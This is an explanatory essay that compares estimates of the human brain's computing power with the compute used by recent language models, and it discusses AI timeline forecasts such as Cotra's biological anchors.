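The blogger Nostalgebraist had made a similar complaint about the model as a whole. He argued that its elaborate structure added little to the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it did, even a requirement as absurd as repeating evolution would eventually become affordable. He also mentioned in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks he was wrong about which input would matter most but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

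Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety at Apollo Research, argued that the model's range of dates was too narrow because Cotra gave the training requirement a very wide distribution but used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

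Alexander thinks that events have ruled out the short-horizon anchor. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long people take to do the tasks that a system can complete. By 2026 the best systems could do tasks that take people hours. Since they had gone well past tasks that take seconds without becoming transformative, he concludes that a horizon of seconds isn't enough. But METR's horizon is the length of a task that a finished system can do, while Cotra's is the length of each example in training. A system could learn mostly from short examples and still complete long tasks, which is one of the possibilities she listed. If the systems of 2026 learned that way, the evidence favours shorter training horizons.

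The record so far supports Cotra's decision to forecast AI from compute and algorithms more than it supports her use of the brain. Correcting the growth rates, with no new evidence about neurons, moved her forecast most of the way to the dates many forecasters now give. The anchors did provide a rough scale, putting the compute requirement many orders of magnitude above what GPT-3 used but within reach this century. Even if transformative AI arrives soon, we won't be able to tell from the date alone which anchor was right, because at the faster rate every anchor from the short horizon to evolution falls between 2028 and 2037.

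### Where the brain figures are still in use

Forecasters have kept using Cotra's method. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both Davidson's model and GATE, a model of AI's economic effects that Epoch AI published in 2025, set the training requirement for human-level AI the way she did. They then divide research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimate how much effective compute must grow to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. An error in the brain figure changes the training requirement in these models, but as in Cotra's, it may shift the date by only a few years.

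Other calculations, such as Sharma's estimate of a civilisation's machine thinking, depend on the brain figure much more directly. Anyone who wants to know how many human-like minds a given amount of hardware could run has to divide by such a figure:

number of minds = total FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s per mind

At its theoretical peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the Colossus cluster could run ten million minds if each needs 10¹³ FLOP/s (the bottom of Carlsmith's range), 100,000 if each needs 10¹⁵, and 1,000 if each needs 10¹⁷. A brain figure that is ten times too low makes the number of minds ten times too high, because no growth trend reduces the effect of the error here.

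## How do present AI systems compare with the estimates?

The functional method had to start from programs with narrow abilities, such as the speech and translation systems that Drexler compared with the brain in 2019. Language models can now write software, analyse contracts and find security flaws. Because some developers publish their models' sizes, we can calculate how much computing power a broadly capable system uses and compare it with Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

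### The computation behind one token

Language models handle text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. For each token, a model does one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP, for every parameter it uses.

The French company Mistral AI released the parameters of its model Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has about a trillion parameters but uses only some of them at a time. It contains 128 specialised sub-networks, and each step uses four of them plus one that is always active. That leaves about 52 billion active parameters, so the calculation is:

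2 × 52×10⁹ ≈ 10¹¹ FLOP per token

10¹¹ × 100 tokens per second = 10¹³ FLOP/s

The speed is an assumption, but it's close to what similar models achieve. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 tokens per second for a model with 49 billion active parameters, which comes to about 8×10¹² FLOP/s.

The table applies the same calculation to other models. The sizes and scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, except for Mistral's size, which is the final figure. The scores are from the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests.

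| Model | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 3×10¹² | 39 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 billion | 4×10¹² | 42 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 8×10¹² | 45 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | 8×10¹² | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 10¹³ | 36 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 52 billion | 10¹³ | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 2×10¹³ | 44 |

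All seven models are near or below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Using more computation per token doesn't reliably bring a higher score. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, beats Mistral's model with about a third as much. The computation needed for a given level of performance is also still falling. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new base model performs about as well as V4 Pro's base model, with at most a third of the active parameters.

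OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 52.7 on the same index, but OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size. If it used ten times as much computation per token as Mistral Large 4, it would need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at the same speed, a tenth of Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵.

### Long contexts, human speed and many copies

Two FLOP per parameter is too low a count when a model has a lot of text to take into account. It compares each new token with the earlier ones, a process called attention, so the work grows with the length of the text. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses this formula:

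FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters + 4 × layers × heads × head size × tokens so far

Each layer makes several comparisons in parallel, called heads, and the head size is the number of values in each comparison. Suppose a model with 52 billion active parameters has 60 layers and 64 heads of size 128. For each new token, attention then adds about 2 million FLOP per earlier token. This doubles the total computation per new token after about 53,000 tokens, and after a million tokens the model needs 2×10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run at the same speed. Newer designs reduce this by compressing or skipping much of the earlier text.

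A hundred tokens per second is also much faster than people read or write. At four words per second, Cotra's figure for human reading, the model would process about five tokens per second. With a short text, it needs only 5×10¹¹ FLOP/s to do this, a twentieth of the bottom of Carlsmith's range. But many models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so at a person's reading speed they would take longer than a person to finish a task.

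Carlsmith's definition of matching the brain includes a deadline, which suggests a fairer comparison:

FLOP/s needed = FLOP per token × tokens used ÷ time a person takes

If a person needs an hour for a task and Mistral's model needs a million tokens, the model's computation averages about 3×10¹³ FLOP/s over that hour. If a hundred copies work on the task at once and each uses a million tokens, the total is 3×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, above Carlsmith's best guess. The number of tokens and copies can therefore matter more than the size of the model.

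Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* reports that the final version of Mistral Large 4, at its highest reasoning setting, averages 20 minutes per index task. At 100 tokens per second, that would be 120,000 tokens, or about 10¹⁶ FLOP. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do that much computation in 12 seconds.

### What one chip can do

In 2020, reaching 10¹⁵ FLOP/s took ten V100 processors. Nvidia now rates a single B200 at about 4.5×10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, so 22 of them would reach the top of Carlsmith's range.

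By this measure, Mistral Large 4 uses about 0.2% of one chip's computing power at 100 tokens per second. Yet Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, says that Mistral asks for four B200s or B300s to run it. The extra chips are needed for their memory, because the file takes up about 610 gigabytes even with each parameter compressed to four bits, and a B200 holds at most 192.

Memory also limits the speed. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the time per token, for a model on one chip, as the longer of two times:

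time to read the parameters = bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth

time for the arithmetic = 2 × parameters × users served at once ÷ peak FLOP/s

A B200 can read about 8,000 gigabytes per second. A model that always used the same 52 billion parameters, at half a byte each, would take 3.3 milliseconds to read them but only 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one user's token. The arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Serving more users at once makes better use of the chip, because the chip can read each parameter once and apply it to every user's token. Reading and arithmetic take equal time at about 140 users, or more for models like Mistral's, in which different tokens use different sub-networks.

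Measurements show how large the effect is. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) tested a model with 13 billion active parameters on a server with four AMD accelerators, which have a combined peak of about 1.4×10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers:

| Work | Tokens per second | FLOP/s used | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing for one user | 89 | 2×10¹² | 0.2% |
| Writing for 64 users | 1,327 | 3×10¹³ | 2% |
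| Reading long inputs | up to 10,431 | 3×10¹⁴ | 19% |

The FLOP/s column counts only two FLOP per active parameter, so it slightly understates the computation. Reading is faster than writing because the server can process many tokens of an existing text at once but has to generate new tokens one at a time.

A chip's peak speed is a poor guide to whether it could run a brain-like program. A B200 exceeds 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but if the program had to store one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, it would need 100 terabytes of memory, which would take more than 500 B200s to hold.

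### Scaling up from language

Language models offer a broader starting point for the functional method than edge detection or speech transcription. Byrnes once guessed that at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores information that a 2022 language model also contained. The table uses 10% and a more cautious 1%, and treats both as shares of the whole brain.

| Speed of Mistral Large 4 | FLOP/s used | Brain, if the share is 10% | Brain, if the share is 1% |
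|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens per second | 5×10¹¹ | 5×10¹² | 5×10¹³ |
| 100 tokens per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |

None of the results is above Carlsmith's best guess. But Byrnes was talking about stored information, and a part of the brain could store little information and still do a lot of computation. Someone who replied to him also objected that the comparison assumes, without proving it, that the model already has everything required for human-level language. If the model lacks something that takes a thousand times as much computation, all the results in the table are too low.

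### Training and the human lifetime

Training has taken far more computation than a human childhood, on most estimates of the brain. Epoch AI put the training of Grok 4, a model that xAI released in July 2025, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. This was the largest published estimate as of September 2025, and it is an outside estimate, since xAI hasn't published the total. Compared with a billion seconds of brain activity, the result depends heavily on the brain figure:

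| Brain's computing power | One lifetime | Lifetimes in Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 |

Smaller models take much less. Training a language model takes about six FLOP per active parameter for each token, two to process the token and about four to work backwards from the error. If Mistral had trained its model on 10¹³ tokens, the total would be:

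6 × 52×10⁹ × 10¹³ ≈ 3×10²⁴ FLOP

That is only three lifetimes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The true figure is probably higher. Lautier reports that Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each is about as fast as a B200 and ran at 40% of its peak, they could have done this much computation in five days, but the reinforcement learning after the preview alone took Mistral three weeks.

### The gap in data

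In *Hostages*, an essay about the future of mathematics, Mordecki (2026) says that the largest models train on about 10¹³ words or tokens, while a person encounters perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood. By these figures, a model gets 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a person. Mordecki calls his comparisons crude and gives no source for the figures, but an error of a few times would hardly matter with a gap this large. Someone reading four words per second without a break would need about 60,000 years to read 10¹³ tokens.

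This gap accounts for most of the training computation. If a model with 52 billion active parameters could learn as much from 10⁹ words, which nobody knows how to achieve, training it would take about 4×10²⁰ FLOP. A single B200 at 40% of its peak could do that in under three days.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, argues that counting words misses most of what a child learns from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry a byte per second, the child's brain has received:

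16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2×10⁶ bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

At four bytes per token, 10¹³ tokens contain only 4×10¹³ bytes. Measured in bytes, the child has received more data than the model, and the brain may be less efficient at learning than it seems. However, much of what the eyes send is repetitive. People born blind receive none of it and still learn language and reasoning, so vision can't fully explain how people learn from so few words. Evolution may be part of the explanation too, by giving babies brains that are already good at learning.

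### Byrnes on wasted computation

Byrnes thinks that as much computing power as the brain has is enough for human-level intelligence, and that developers lack the brain's learning algorithm. In essays published in 2025, he argued that language models will not lead to the most powerful AI. He expects it to come from a method nobody has found yet, which would learn more like the cortex and need far less computation to train and run. He points out that people developed language, science and technology without text from anyone who already had them, while language models get much of their ability by imitating what people have written.

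If he is right, hardware has not been the obstacle for years. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, could do the computation of a human lifetime in less than three hours at peak speed. Researchers would instead be short of ideas, and one good idea could suddenly make existing machines much more capable.

Critics have told Byrnes that memory would still be a problem, because a brain stores something at every synapse. He thinks counting synapses overstates the brain's storage by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Ten neighbouring synapses might act as one connection, for example. The brain might also need a thousand synapses to store a fact that it uses in a thousand different calculations, while a computer could store it once. If the factor is 1,000, the 100 terabytes shrink to 100 gigabytes, which would fit on one B200. His critics answer that spare capacity can help a network learn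 from few examples, so removing it might remove the ability Byrnes wants to copy.

The comparison with a human lifetime suggests that AI training is wasteful only if the brain's computing power is low. If a brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, Grok 4's training used only as much computation as a brain does in five lifetimes, and the argument that training is wasteful then depends on how much more data models use than people do. A language model also learns far more facts, languages and programming tools than any person, which accounts for some of the extra computation.

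### Do test scores measure what a brain can do?

LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agree with Byrnes that language models are not the way to human-level intelligence, but they focus mainly on what the models can't do. LeCun argues that predicting text doesn't give a system a model of the physical world that it could use to plan. Marcus argues that neural networks reason unreliably when a problem differs from their training data, and he wants to combine them with systems that manipulate explicit symbols. If either is right, a model could match people on many tests and still lack some of the brain's abilities, so we could learn little from its FLOP/s about how much computing power the full range of those abilities requires.

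The models' uneven scores give them some support. These come from Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*:

| Test | Mistral Large 4 (preview) | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 61.7% | 74.1% | 74.2% |
| Working in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench) | 22.7% | 59.6% | 19.7% |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 54.7% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
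| Legal work (Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark) | 15.8% | 5.4% | 6.7% |

Astra is far ahead at working in a terminal and behind Mistral's model on legal work. A person who could do the first three jobs this well might also fail the fourth without training, so unevenness alone doesn't separate models from people. The table has no human scores, so it's hard to say how far any model falls short.

A model can also score low for reasons other than a lack of ability. Tom's Hardware lists Astra at 0% on a security test on which Mistral's model scored 82%, but notes that Astra declined some of the tasks. Ability can also improve while a model's size stays the same. Lautier reports that three weeks of further training raised Mistral's model from 28% to 41% on the terminal test. The computation per token did not change, so software limited the earlier score and may limit the later one too.

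The main difficulty in using failures as evidence about computing power is that when a model with 10¹³ FLOP/s fails at something people can do, it may need either more computation or a better program for the same hardware. Marcus and LeCun both favour the second explanation, so even if they are right about what today's models lack, that wouldn't show that Carlsmith's estimates are too low.

### Tasks for which low estimates were enough

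Successes are easier to interpret, because a machine that does a task must have had enough computing power for it. One of Carlsmith's examples was solving a complex software problem within an hour. DeepSeek's model now solves nearly three quarters of the problems in a software engineering test, using about 3×10¹² FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second. The hours-long tasks in METR's measurements provide similar evidence.

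Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from security competitions, also allows a comparison with humans. Zhang and colleagues, who assembled the set in 2024, recorded how long the fastest human team took on each challenge. The times range from two minutes to nearly 25 hours. At that time, the best models working without extra guidance solved only challenges that had taken the fastest team 11 minutes or less. Mistral says its model solves 93% of the set. That is the company's own figure, and some of the improvement may come from the training data, because solutions to old challenges are often available online.

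These results count against the idea that expert work with text and code takes close to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. They fit Carlsmith's judgement that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough, but his claim was about a single program that could do every cognitive task a person can. They also don't show how much computation the brain does, since a program may need less than the brain for the same task.

The tests also cover an unusual selection of human abilities. People have produced enormous amounts of text and code for models to learn from, but there is no comparable record of how to handle tools or move through a crowded room. The cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is best known for coordinating movement, so a model that writes software at 10¹³ FLOP/s gives little indication of how much computation the cerebellum's work requires.
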